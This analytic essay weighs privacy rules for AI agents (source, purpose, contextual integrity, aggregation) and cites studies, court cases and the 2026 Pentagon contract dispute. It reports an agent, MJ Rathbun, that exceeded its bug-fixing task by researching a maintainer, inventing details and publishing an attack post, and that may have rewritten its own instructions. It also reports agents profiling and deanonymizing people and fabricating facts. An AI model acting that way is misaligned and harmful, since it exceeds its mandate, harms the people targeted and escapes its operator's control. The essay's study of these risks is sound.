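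*Mind the Gap* is right about where many of the remedies are, but the two sides are closer than it suggests. Its quotation about purposes "being too wide" comes from a law firm's summary. The ICO itself warns of purposes "being set too broadly", which is something organizations do. The ICO also names the design of agentic systems as a key concern, and its example of poor implementation is connecting a system to databases that the task doesn't need.

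Osmond and Jego's argument also confuses what an agent can do with what it is used for. An agent with web search and email can find Dana for a reunion or for a stalker, using the same prompt and tools. Restricting its tools limits the damage but doesn't help the agent distinguish between these purposes.

Even a well-specified purpose doesn't specify the steps an agent will take to achieve it. Companies usually assess a system's privacy risks before they deploy it, but *Regulating AI Agents* points out that this is hard when nobody can specify in advance which personal data an agent will process or why. Suppose the organizer asks an agent to invite Dana. The agent may look at the race results to check that she still lives at the address, then read the forum to find out whether she is well enough to travel. The organizer declared neither of these sub-goals, though each helps with the invitation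 in some way.

The EU regulators addressed the corporate version of this problem by letting related operations share one overall purpose, but they warned controllers against using a broad purpose to justify processing only remotely connected to it. They also barred collecting data unnecessary for the purpose. The equivalent rule for agents is that a sub-goal inherits the user's purpose only if the task requires it. An agent handling the invitation could therefore look up an address but not a medical history, even for a considerate reason.

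A rule that applies only when an agent gathers information would not cover information the agent already remembers. Suppose the person suing Dana loses, and months later asks the same agent to help write an angry post about her. The agent already has her address, so it doesn't need to visit the register, and the rule wouldn't apply. The Article 29 Working Party treated everything after collection, starting with storage, as further processing that must pass the compatibility test. An agent following that principle would have to check the purpose again every time it retrieved a fact, and its memory would need to record why it had originally obtained the fact.

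*Regulating AI Agents* adds that there may be no single original purpose to check against. For example, a personal agent might notice a phone number while sorting email, and that number may have no clear purpose. The cautious approach is for the agent to use such a fact only for the task in which it found it, but this would make the agent noticeably less helpful to people who want it to remember things.

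### Whose purpose counts?

When the organizer asks for Dana's address, at least two parties have a purpose. The organizer wants to invite her. The company that runs the agent wants to provide a service, and perhaps to improve its product or sell advertising.

European law mainly regulates the company. Recital 18 of the Regulation excludes what a private person does in a "purely personal or household activity", but not the businesses that provide the means to do it, so the organizer is probably exempt and the company is not. This is a sensible way to regulate businesses, but it means the law applies least to the purpose that matters most to Dana. It is also not always clear which company is responsible, since one may build the model, another the agent and a third the tools. The ICO lists this as a separate risk.

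A rule for agents has to consider both the user's purpose and the company's. The user's purpose should determine whether the agent looks up the address and discloses it, and the company's should determine whether the agent keeps it afterwards. A reunion might justify finding Dana once, but not keeping a permanent record of her.

Sometimes an agent also pursues an aim that neither its user nor the company gave it. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun appears to have done this in February 2026. It submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates this to February 11.

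Shambaugh gave his own version in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The agent went through his record of code contributions to build a case that he was a hypocrite, and speculated that he felt threatened. It also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and used what it found to argue that he was "better than this". It invented some of the details. A few days later, Shambaugh wrote that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side.

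The person running the agent later came forward anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh published on The Shamblog. The operator had set it up to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and denied telling it to attack anyone or reading the post before it was published. Nobody has verified this account. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. His evidence includes the agent's activity log, which he had reported on earlier on The Shamblog. The agent published the post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of work that continued day and night.

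The operator also released the instructions file that defined the agent's personality. Its "only real rule" was to avoid being offensive and not to leak private material, followed by "Everything else is fair game." For personal information, this is a very loose source rule. Shambaugh says the agent found its material on the open internet, so it may well have complied.

A purpose rule would have had a better chance of stopping the agent. Fixing bugs in matplotlib requires reading the code, the contribution policy and Shambaugh's comments on the proposed change, but not gathering personal information from elsewhere on the internet. Under that rule, the agent should have stopped at the search, before it had anything to publish.

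But the operator's instructions also told the agent to blog frequently about its work and document its dealings with other developers. A post about a rejected contribution fits those instructions, and an agent could describe research on the person who rejected it as background for the post. The agent's stated purpose could also change, because the instructions file allowed the agent to edit it. The file told the agent not to "stand down" when it was right, and the operator didn't know when that line had appeared. If the agent wrote it, the agent had changed its own aims, and any rule that judged purpose by the file would have changed with them.

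A narrower purpose that expressly excluded personal research on maintainers would have left less room for this, but someone would still have had to apply it. When the agent reported comments from other developers, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me", which left the agent to judge whether its own actions served the purpose.

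## Contextual integrity: judging the whole flow of information

Scott Shambaugh's record of code contributions was public long before an agent used it against him. Developers normally look at such a record to decide how far to trust someone's code, but the agent showed it to strangers as evidence of hypocrisy. A rule based on source treats both uses alike, and a rule based on purpose separates them only if someone has stated the purpose narrowly enough. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity addresses such changes directly, because it judges each flow of information from one party to another by the norms of its setting.

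### From two kinds of norms to five parameters

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) sought to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public, a problem that existing theories of privacy handled badly. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", the idea that different areas of social life have their own principles for distributing goods. Her early version of contextual integrity had one kind of norm for what people may appropriately reveal in a setting and another for where the information may go next. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, Zimmer (2005) illustrates the second kind with a doctor who may tell colleagues a patient's symptoms to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name.

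Her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the data subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient, such as confidentiality, the subject's consent, a legal duty, a sale, or reciprocity, where each side can learn about the other.

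Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, explains that these norms apply to people according to their roles. Two people may be doctor and patient on Monday and neighbors on Saturday, and different norms apply to each relationship. She also insists on specifying all five parameters, because people fill in missing ones differently. For example, "Your medical history went to a company" could describe an insurer paying a claim or an advertiser buying a list.

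The theory contains no presumption against sharing. Tenants tell landlords about their finances and taxpayers tell the government what they earn, but on Nissenbaum's account neither group gives up any privacy, because these flows fit the norms. She rejects the view that privacy is a right to control one's information or restrict access to it, according to book extracts published by Internet2, a university networking consortium.

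Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, judge a practice by first identifying the setting, then describing the flow of information and comparing it with the norms that apply. A flow that breaks a norm is suspect but may still be justified, and the norm itself may be bad. The evaluator therefore considers who gains and who loses, how the flow affects values such as fairness and freedom of speech, and whether it serves the aims of the setting.

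Nissenbaum's main example of that last step is medicine. The usual argument for medical confidentiality is that exposure harms patients, and one could weigh that harm against an employer's interest in hiring healthy people. She adds that patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which makes them and others sicker and defeats the purpose of having doctors. The same reasoning can also justify telling public health officials about an infectious disease against the patient's wishes.

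### Where source and purpose fit in

The theory accounts for origin through the sender and the transmission principle, but origin alone doesn't determine whether a flow is appropriate. Nissenbaum suggests comparing the parameters for paper court records in a courthouse with those for the same records online. The subject and the type of information are the same, but the online recipients include everyone with an internet connection, and nobody has to go to the courthouse and ask. She makes a similar point about video cameras in the street. Passers-by could always see each other, but people on camera can't see who is watching them, so the flow is no longer reciprocal.

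In contextual integrity, the relevant purposes are the aims of the setting, not those of whoever wants the information. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that a setting's aims define it, and that she had not emphasized them enough before. An advertiser may honestly state a specific purpose, but that doesn't entitle it to a patient's diagnosis, because advertising isn't an aim of medicine.

The five parameters don't include the requester's own purpose, which is rather surprising to anyone coming from data protection law. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum, urged her to add a parameter for use, and by 2019 she was "increasingly persuaded". She was concerned that a company barred from receiving another company's data could get the data by buying that company. Roemmich, Martin and Schaub (2026) add purpose as a sixth parameter in *CA-CI*. They argue that the original five leave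 it implicit in the transmission principle, which makes it hard to notice when someone in the same setting starts using data for something new.

### One permission and no prohibition

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned part of the theory into formal logic. Nissenbaum was one of the four authors. Their norms can be positive, allowing a flow, or negative, forbidding one. Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants*, state the resulting test in words: a flow is appropriate if at least one norm allows it and no norm explicitly forbids it. If P is the set of positive norms and N the set of negative ones, then for any flow f:

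appropriate(f) ⇔ (some p in P allows f) and (no n in N forbids f)

Norms in this model can also depend on what has already happened or on what must happen later. Nissenbaum quotes one from HIPAA, the American health privacy law, under which patients can receive their own psychotherapy notes only if their psychiatrist has approved it first. A general norm might let a clinic give patients their records, but the clinic must still withhold these notes until the psychiatrist approves. Barth and colleagues found that their logic could express many of the privacy provisions in HIPAA and in American laws on children's and financial data. They also showed that a computer can answer several questions about compliance using standard procedures.

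The formal test is stricter than the theory in one respect. Nissenbaum calls a flow appropriate if it conforms to the norms "or at least" doesn't contravene them, so a flow that no norm covers might be appropriate. It fails the formal test because no norm permits it. The difference is large for agents because much of what they do is new.

### Dana's phone number and address

Suppose Dana emailed her new phone number to a few old classmates, including the reunion organizer, and asked them to keep it to themselves. A plausible norm of friendship specifies all five parameters: a friend (the sender) may give another friend (the recipient) the phone number (the information type) of a person (the data subject) if that person has agreed (the transmission principle).

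If the organizer wants to call Dana, the agent can retrieve the number, because the organizer is a recipient Dana chose. If the organizer asks the agent to put the number on a contact list for forty classmates, the norm doesn't permit it, because Dana hasn't agreed. A negative norm against breaking confidences also forbids it. A source rule would treat the two requests alike because both draw on the same email. A purpose rule would too, because both are for the reunion, unless someone had defined the purpose more narrowly than "organizing the reunion".

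A typical norm for the register, by contrast, might allow the registry to tell anyone who asks about a property who owns it. The table compares each original flow with what the agent would do.

| Parameter | Dana's email | Agent adds her number to the list | Property register | Agent looks up Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Dana | The organizer, through the agent | The registry | The registry, through the agent |
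| Recipient | A friend | Forty classmates | Anyone asking about the property | Someone looking for Dana |
| Data subject | Dana, as a friend | Dana, as a former classmate | Dana, as an owner | Dana, as a private person |
| Type of information | Phone number | Phone number | Who owns this property | Where this person lives |
| Transmission principle | In confidence | No condition | Legal duty to register, open to inspection | On request, without her knowledge |

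The last two columns contain the same name and address, but here the search starts with the name and looks for the address. A norm that lets a buyer find out who owns a house doesn't automatically let a stranger find out which house is Dana's. The person suing her can rely on a different norm, from the courts, that lets people who bring a case find the defendant and deliver the papers. The organizer has no such norm for getting the address, though a norm that allowed an invitation to be passed on would be enough. The former partner has no norm to rely on either, but he will say he is the organizer.

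An evaluator could also ask whether the register's norm is a good one. Registers exist partly so that buyers can trust sellers. Some owners who fear being found may register their homes through companies or relatives, which makes the register less useful to buyers. Restricting searches by name might therefore serve the register's purpose as well as Dana's interests.

### What people expect of public records

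Researchers can test contextual integrity by asking people whether it is acceptable to share the same public record with different recipients. If most people cared only that the record was public, they would give roughly the same answer for every recipient.

Kirsten Martin, a business ethics scholar, and Nissenbaum published survey experiments on public records in 2017. They used factorial vignettes, short scenarios in which researchers vary several details at once and work out statistically which ones affect people's ratings. Respondents don't have to explain their reasons, which people often do badly. As Martin and Nissenbaum (2020) summarize in *What Is It About Location?*, people had "highly modulated" expectations about information in public records, so their answers depended on the circumstances. By contrast, earlier studies had found that people would readily share supposedly private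 information with the right recipient for the right purpose.

The 2020 article extends this work to location tracking in public places. A nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans rated scenarios from "Definitely Not OK" to "Definitely OK". Respondents objected more to tracking that revealed a place, such as a home or workplace, than to tracking that produced GPS coordinates. The length of the tracking no longer affected their ratings once a scenario stated what the tracker had inferred from it. As in the earlier studies, people objected most to flows to data brokers.

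These results suggest that ordinary people do not regard public information as free for any use. They support the full theory less strongly, because Martin and Nissenbaum did not vary all five parameters and deliberately did not assess whether the norms people expressed were legitimate. Nissenbaum also invented the theory, although it could easily have failed the test.

*How public should public records be?* (Kelley, 2012) reports on a mail survey of 134 adults in the Pacific Northwest about online records of campaign contributions and property sales. The survey found that easy online access raised privacy concerns and might make some people less willing to take part in public activities. If fewer people donate to campaigns because strangers can look them up, disclosure reduces the political participation it was supposed to protect.

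### A survey in which the recipient made no difference

A more recent experiment complicates the case for both contextual integrity and purpose rules. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, presented at the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Each rated 30 vignettes in which someone shared their conversations, for 9,000 judgments in all. The researchers varied seven factors, including who received the data, where the recipient was, what the data was for and whether the user had consented.

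Respondents disliked nearly all of it, rating the vignettes on average 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern. Collection without users' knowledge lowered appropriateness by about four points compared with asking for their consent, and raised concern by 2.4. Leaving in identifying details lowered appropriateness by two points and raised concern by 2.3. Failing to anonymize the conversations lowered appropriateness slightly, but its effect on concern narrowly missed statistical significance.

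Nothing else had a detectable effect. Respondents rated a hospital about the same as an insurance company or a big technology company, and research about the same as personalized advertising. Tran and colleagues conclude that people judge chatbot data mainly by procedural safeguards, which they classify as transmission principles. They particularly emphasize consent. But in their data, ratings did not detectably differ between asking users in advance and merely informing them, so respondents seem to have cared about whether users were told at all.

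Recipient and purpose may still matter. Tran and colleagues combined the factors at random, so a respondent might have read about a hospital in China using conversations about work to fight terrorism. Contextual integrity predicts that factors matter in combination. A hospital is an appropriate recipient when the purpose is treatment but not when it is marketing, and averaging over all its purposes can hide both effects. The researchers acknowledge that their methods could not isolate more complex flows without raising the risk of false positives, and were more likely to miss real effects than to report spurious ones. They also suggest that people may object to any sharing of chatbot data, which would make the effects of other factors harder to detect.

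### What is an agent like?

A rule that relies on settled norms works poorly for new technology. People haven't had time to agree on what an agent may do with a stranger's race results, for example. If a developer applies the formal test strictly, the agent must refuse any use of information that existing norms don't permit. This would protect Dana but make the agent nearly useless to everyone else.

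The traditional way to judge a new setting is to find an older one that resembles it. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a 2025 critique, law professor Diamantis describes how scholars compared search engines to public libraries. A library that gave outsiders a reader's borrowing history would normally break library norms, so a search engine that shares search histories is suspect too, unless the sharing helps people with their research.

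This doesn't work smoothly for agents because they resemble, in some ways, several older roles with different norms. A librarian would help anyone use the property register, a secretary would look up Dana because the boss asked, and a careful private detective would want to know why the client was looking for her. Which role we compare the agent to largely decides the case.

Diamantis thinks this freedom would benefit corporations if courts adopted the theory, because corporations appear in court repeatedly and can pay for the most sophisticated arguments about which analogy fits and which social values a flow promotes. He also cites the sociologist James Rule, who doubted that conscientious analysts with the same facts would reach the same conclusion.

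Nissenbaum had already written in 2019 that evaluators don't need to find an older counterpart to a new flow of information. They can map the new flow by its five parameters, then consider interests, values and the aims of the setting directly. This avoids the argument about librarians and detectives, but a well-funded party has just as much room to argue about how to weigh values. Diamantis concedes that he has not compared contextual integrity with its rivals, and that all of them may be worse.

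Much of the difficulty for agents comes from expecting one procedure both to set the standard for which flows of information are appropriate and to guide each decision. The full evaluation resembles what utilitarians call a criterion of right, and few people would want an agent to work through it from scratch in the seconds before it sends an email. Developers could do the evaluation in advance and publish the resulting norms for the agent to apply. Companies would then write the norms, so Diamantis's worry would remain. But outsiders can criticize a published norm about property registers more easily than thousands of separate judgments about people like Dana.

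### Bad norms and a test for dignity

Even where norms exist, they may be unjust. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favor of established norms because she takes them to reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She acknowledges the objection that this is naive, and that practices often last because they suit powerful people. She hopes careful evaluation will expose these cases too. Diamantis cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that norm-based analysis can overlook the particular needs of vulnerable people.

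Dana's case could easily become an example. In many families, a husband can ask his wife's relatives where she is, and they will tell him. An agent that had learned this norm would tell him even on the night she leaves him. An agent that only checks whether a flow of information fits a norm can't condemn the norm in that situation, but the full theory can, because it also considers the interests at stake, including her safety.

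As a safeguard, Roemmich and colleagues propose that a flow of information must both fit its setting and leave everyone with the minimum conditions of a dignified life. They take these conditions from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten central capabilities, which includes bodily integrity (moving freely and being secure against violent assault) and control over one's environment.

Roemmich and colleagues apply the framework to Foodinho, a delivery company that rated its riders. A customer's rating of a delivery fits the norms of a marketplace when the company uses it to evaluate the service. When the company uses the same rating to evaluate the worker, the five original parameters barely change, but the purpose does, and it is no longer clear whether the use fits marketplace norms. Turning to dignity, they find that secretly profiling workers for automated decisions threatens their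 practical reasoning and their control over their environment. The proposed remedies include notice, consent and a chance to see and contest the ratings.

The extra test would protect Dana from a norm that exposes her to violence. It also lets a developer rule out some flows without first settling every dispute about custom. But the agent has to recognize the danger before it can apply the test, and neither the organizer's request nor the former partner's imitation of it mentions violence. A developer could have the agent withhold every home address from private individuals, but the agent would then be judging a type of information instead of the whole flow.

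### The vocabulary without the theory

AI researchers have adopted contextual integrity quickly, partly because its five parameters fit easily into a prompt. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position* that most of this work leaves out the theory. They checked nine papers on language models against four tenets: privacy means appropriate flow of information, norms determine what is appropriate, a flow has five parameters, and the norms need ethical evaluation.

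Seven of the nine used all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information; the rest measured things like leaks of sensitive data or breaches of regulations. None used real social norms or evaluated whether its norms were legitimate.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object particularly to using the law or survey respondents' preferences as substitutes for norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. Patients may dislike a rule that makes doctors report certain diseases, but the rule serves the aims of medicine. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also found that none of the papers they reviewed had checked whether models changed their answers when someone reworded a question or reordered the options.

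The form-filling assistant that Ghalebikesabi and colleagues built at Google DeepMind illustrates the problem. It writes out the features of a flow on an "information flow card" before deciding whether to share anything. But the researchers define a privacy leak as sharing information that isn't necessary for the task, and they relied on human annotators to say which fields were appropriate. In practice, this is close to a purpose rule expressed in the language of contextual integrity. The rule may well be useful, and the researchers acknowledge that eliciting social norms is a research challenge in itself.

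Outside AI research, quantitative studies of human-computer interaction also rarely engage with the full framework when they evaluate flows, according to *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* (Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak, 2024).

The critique's standard is hard to meet. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu want researchers, governments and industry to deliberate about norms, but a developer who needs thousands of labeled examples this month can't wait for those groups to agree. The two accept that the existing papers remain useful and mainly ask their authors to claim less, which seems fair. A model that does well on those papers' tests has learned to withhold details a form doesn't need, or to follow HIPAA, but it couldn't use either skill to decide whether forty classmates may have Dana's phone number.

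## When public facts are combined into a profile

Deciding whether forty classmates may have Dana's phone number involves only one fact. Agents also combine facts, and a rule that works for each fact separately can still give the wrong answer for the combination.

If a rule is applied to one item at a time and allows both Dana's address and her race results, it also allows the two together. Someone who has her address knows where she lives, and with her race results they also know when she goes out alone. The same problem arises with any number of items. Twenty allowed facts can form more than a million different collections (2 to the power of 20), but the rule has been applied only to the twenty that contain a single fact.

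Inferred facts are harder still, because they have no source of their own. Nobody published the fact that Dana wrote the forum post. A source rule could allow any conclusion drawn from permitted facts, but then an agent may reveal anything it can work out from public material, and the rule gets looser as models get better at reasoning. Or the rule could require a separate source for each conclusion. Then an agent that knows a colleague is in Tokyo until Friday can't mention that she will miss Thursday's lunch. The same choice arises whenever software that attaches labels to data merges two files.

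### Practical obscurity

The main American case on combining public facts into a profile is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press freedom group had asked the FBI for Charles Medico's "rap sheet", its summary of his arrests, charges and convictions. Pennsylvania's crime commission had identified his family's company as dominated by organized crime. The reporters wanted only what was already a matter of public record, and an appeals court thought Medico's privacy interest in such material was minimal at best.

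The Supreme Court disagreed. The individual entries were in court records, but finding them meant searching place by place, and the FBI's file removed that difficulty. The government called this difficulty "practical obscurity", and the Court held that Medico had an interest in preserving it. The justices noted that 47 states restricted access to summaries of criminal histories even though the events in them were public.

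The Court also refused to consider why the reporters wanted the file, holding that release under the Freedom of Information Act can't depend on who is asking or for what purpose. The case for release depends on how much a record reveals about the government's own conduct, and a private citizen's rap sheet usually reveals very little. The FBI could therefore withhold such files as a category, without weighing each request. This rule restricts a file because it is a compilation, regardless of where the facts came from or why the requester wants them.

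Later cases made the role of effort and expense more explicit. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices agreed that tracking a car by GPS was a search, although anyone on the road could have seen the car. Justice Alito wrote that before the digital age, following a suspect for a long time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken", so people could reasonably expect that nobody was doing it. *Carpenter* applied the same reasoning to phone records, which had logged Timothy Carpenter's position an average of 101 times a day. The Court recognized a reasonable expectation of privacy in "the whole" of a person's movements, including those that strangers could have observed one by one.

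*Carpenter* involved seven days of records and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would count as a search. The US Supreme Court rejected an exception for shorter periods in *Chatrie*, partly because the police had picked their two hours out of "an all-encompassing database". The majority thought the danger was that the police could pick any hours. An agent is in a similar position with Dana because it could have fetched any of the facts, even if it returns only one.

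None of these rulings binds a private person who asks an agent for a profile. Until recently, the main obstacle for such a person was the work of compiling one.

### What a profile costs now

Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, measured how far that cost has fallen. They built, but did not release, an agent that compiles a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, the agent and three experienced private investigators each researched seven consenting volunteers and answered 88 questions about them. The investigators could also use their professional tools and AI. After about four hours, they scored 55% on average, at a cost of $284. The agent reached the same score for $16, and when it kept going it scored 78% for $70.

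Seven people is a small group, and the contest covered only online research. A real investigator can also telephone the neighbors.

In the second part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, and 89 of them read theirs in full and rated it. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Readers rated theirs 8.2 out of 10 for accuracy. Their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators' rates. Four in five found something that shocked them, and 27% thought the contents could seriously harm them or people close to them.

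Some of the worst findings were inferences. One volunteer had thought an affair was well hidden, but the agent worked out when the volunteer had been with a former and a current partner, and the dates overlapped. Another was certain that their home address appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent must have deduced it. If every page the agent read was public, a rule based on source would not have blocked either finding.

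The agent also made up facts or got them wrong, and 97% of the readers found at least one error. In one dossier, it identified the owner of a Facebook account as the volunteer's sister, but a family had created the account for its cat. Another dossier wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which the volunteer said could end a career. Dana could complain to an office about a false entry in a register, but a false inference first appears in the agent's file, which Dana may never see.

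People can't easily defend themselves by planting false details, either. The researchers tried this for one volunteer, for example by thanking a fictional girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgments. The agent wrote in its dossier that the subject was deliberately leaving misleading information. Only the girlfriend decoy had any effect, which was to use up just 5% more of the agent's budget.

Dana's forum post raises the narrower question of whether an agent can connect a pseudonym to a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose public biographies linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent a description of each person based on their posts. The agent correctly named 226 of them, or 67%, and 90% of the names it offered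 were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

As the researchers acknowledge, these users were probably easier to find than Dana would be, since people who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying very hard to hide. The researchers also tried 33 redacted interviews with scientists, which had not been anonymized for the experiment. The agent seems to have identified nine of the scientists, though the researchers could not fully verify the matches. In a separate test without web search, their system linked 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, with 99% of its guesses correct. An older method that didn't use language models linked only 0.1%. On a harder task, matching the same person's accounts across Reddit's film forums, the system found only 2.8% of the matches.

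Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects pseudonymous users. That slightly overstates the risk to people who post rarely and reveal little, but the paper's explanation is convincing. The models use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but following them up is now cheap enough to identify people nobody would have paid an investigator to find.

### Identification as a side effect

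An agent may identify someone without being asked to. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 60 pairs of invented data tables. Each table had ten records, one table in each pair was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. The researchers gave three models the same tables with three different requests. The first asked for ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. The second asked for anyone who appeared in both tables, with fraud detection as the stated reason in one example. The third named a particular customer and asked for that person's anonymous record.

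The table shows how often each model identified the right person, before and after the researchers added a privacy instruction to its prompt.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40%, then 5% | 13%, then 0% | 77%, then 7% |
| Find anyone in both tables | 48%, then 7% | 85%, then 0% | 92%, then 7% |
| Find a particular customer | 72%, then 20% | 85%, then 2% | 98%, then 3% |

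The top row is the most awkward for anyone writing rules. A source rule would have allowed the task because the agent had permission to read both tables, and a purpose rule would have allowed it because the user's purpose was innocent. Claude 4.5 still identified the person in about three cases out of four.

These tables are small and tidy, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. Ko and colleagues found the same behavior in messier data, though less often. An agent with web access identified ten people from 40 search histories that AOL released in 2006, chosen because they repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. It identified one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations.

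### The Pentagon's contracts

Early in 2026, two AI companies and the US military had to address the problem of combined data in contract language. In January, the Pentagon asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. Anthropic refused to drop its terms prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

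In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) defended the company's restriction on mass domestic surveillance by pointing to the risk of aggregation. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of each person's life, across the whole population. Each purchase may be lawful, but Amodei thought this was only because the law had not caught up. He wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use".

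The Pentagon answered that existing law was enough. It said that it had no intention of spying on Americans, and that it should follow laws and regulations without a private company dictating terms. This is a serious democratic argument, since voters can replace a government but not the management of an AI company. But it doesn't fully address the objection. If "surveillance" means only what surveillance law forbids, the department can promise to avoid it and still compile everything it is allowed to buy.

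OpenAI reached its own deal within days. The first text, published on February 28 in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allowed "all lawful purposes" and prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The word "private" made the prohibition depend on the kind of data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that this would have left out location, browsing and financial records that an agency had bought from data brokers. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance.

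On March 2, OpenAI announced an amendment that bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate" tracking, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place".

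The amendment improves on the first text. It restricts the activity of tracking people and explicitly mentions purchased data, so nobody can claim that such data is exempt. Data that is free on the open web is probably covered too, since the word "including" suggests that purchases are only an example. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" make purpose relevant again. If an analyst asks a neutral question about a purchased dataset and the agent names someone in it, as Claude 4.5 did with the customer tables, it is hard to say whether anyone has deliberately tracked that person.

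Jain, a critic of the contract, told Fortune (2026) that nothing in the published text would stop the Pentagon from changing the policies it cites. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. According to Gizmodo, Senator Ron Wyden called AI profiles built from purchased data "a chilling expansion of mass surveillance" that nobody should allow, regardless of current law.

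The Pentagon had meanwhile labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in March. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), supported the company in a related appeal with a brief on how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and what AI could do with it. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. At the time, observers expected the government to fight the ruling, and the appeal in Washington was still pending. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, stresses that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier. The ruling doesn't limit how the government compiles data, though it protects a company that argues for such a limit.

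### Does a purpose rule do better?

Under a purpose rule, an agent can at least refuse to compile a dossier. "Tell me everything about Dana" doesn't state a purpose. If the user wants to send her an invitation, an agent that gathers only what the task requires would stop once it found a way to contact her, instead of compiling 12,800 words and a dozen photographs. But the rule depends on knowing the real purpose, and her former partner could give a false one.

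Even with an honest user, a purpose rule can fail in the same way as a source rule if the agent applies it one item at a time. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a landlord is reliable. Past evictions are obviously relevant. So are the landlord's debts, because a bank might repossess the building, and a divorce, because it might force a sale. The landlord's health could matter for similar reasons. Each search serves the purpose, but together they give the tenant a file on the landlord's whole life. Because one more fact would nearly always help, the agent has to make the harder judgment of whether the whole file is proportionate to the task.

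Some approved purposes justify very large profiles. National security is a legitimate aim by most standards, and an analyst can nearly always argue that more data would serve it. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* finds that intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that the AI can probably map relationships and predict people's movements. The campaign group adds that governments exempt these agencies from many of the rules they pass, with the UK as its main example. A rule based on purpose would allow much of this profiling if it accepted national security as a good reason.

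### Limiting compilation itself

Developers could instead limit compilation directly. An agent would refuse to build a profile of a private individual, or to connect a pseudonym to a name, regardless of the sources or the reason. The Supreme Court took roughly this approach to rap sheets in 1989, and both rules have the advantage that nobody has to investigate the requester's motives.

Refusing to profile people by default would have some public support. 爱范儿 reports that 42% of the volunteers who answered the dossier study's closing survey thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, while 14% thought they should usually help. Developers have not settled on a practice. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) asked various models to profile 30 consenting computer scientists. Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 70% of the time, while DeepSeek V3 and Meta AI never refused.

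Journalists would lose a good deal. BBC Eye, the BBC's investigative documentary team, says in an article for GIJN that it built a system of agents called Haystack to collect and analyze social media posts for an investigation of Russia's nationalist vigilante movement. Many people in such a movement are private individuals, so an exception for public figures wouldn't cover them. The 1989 ruling has limited journalists in similar ways. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which lost that case, says the Associated Press was refused John Walker Lindh's clemency petition. To overcome the privacy objection, reporters need evidence that a document will reveal something about the government, and they often can't get that evidence without the document.

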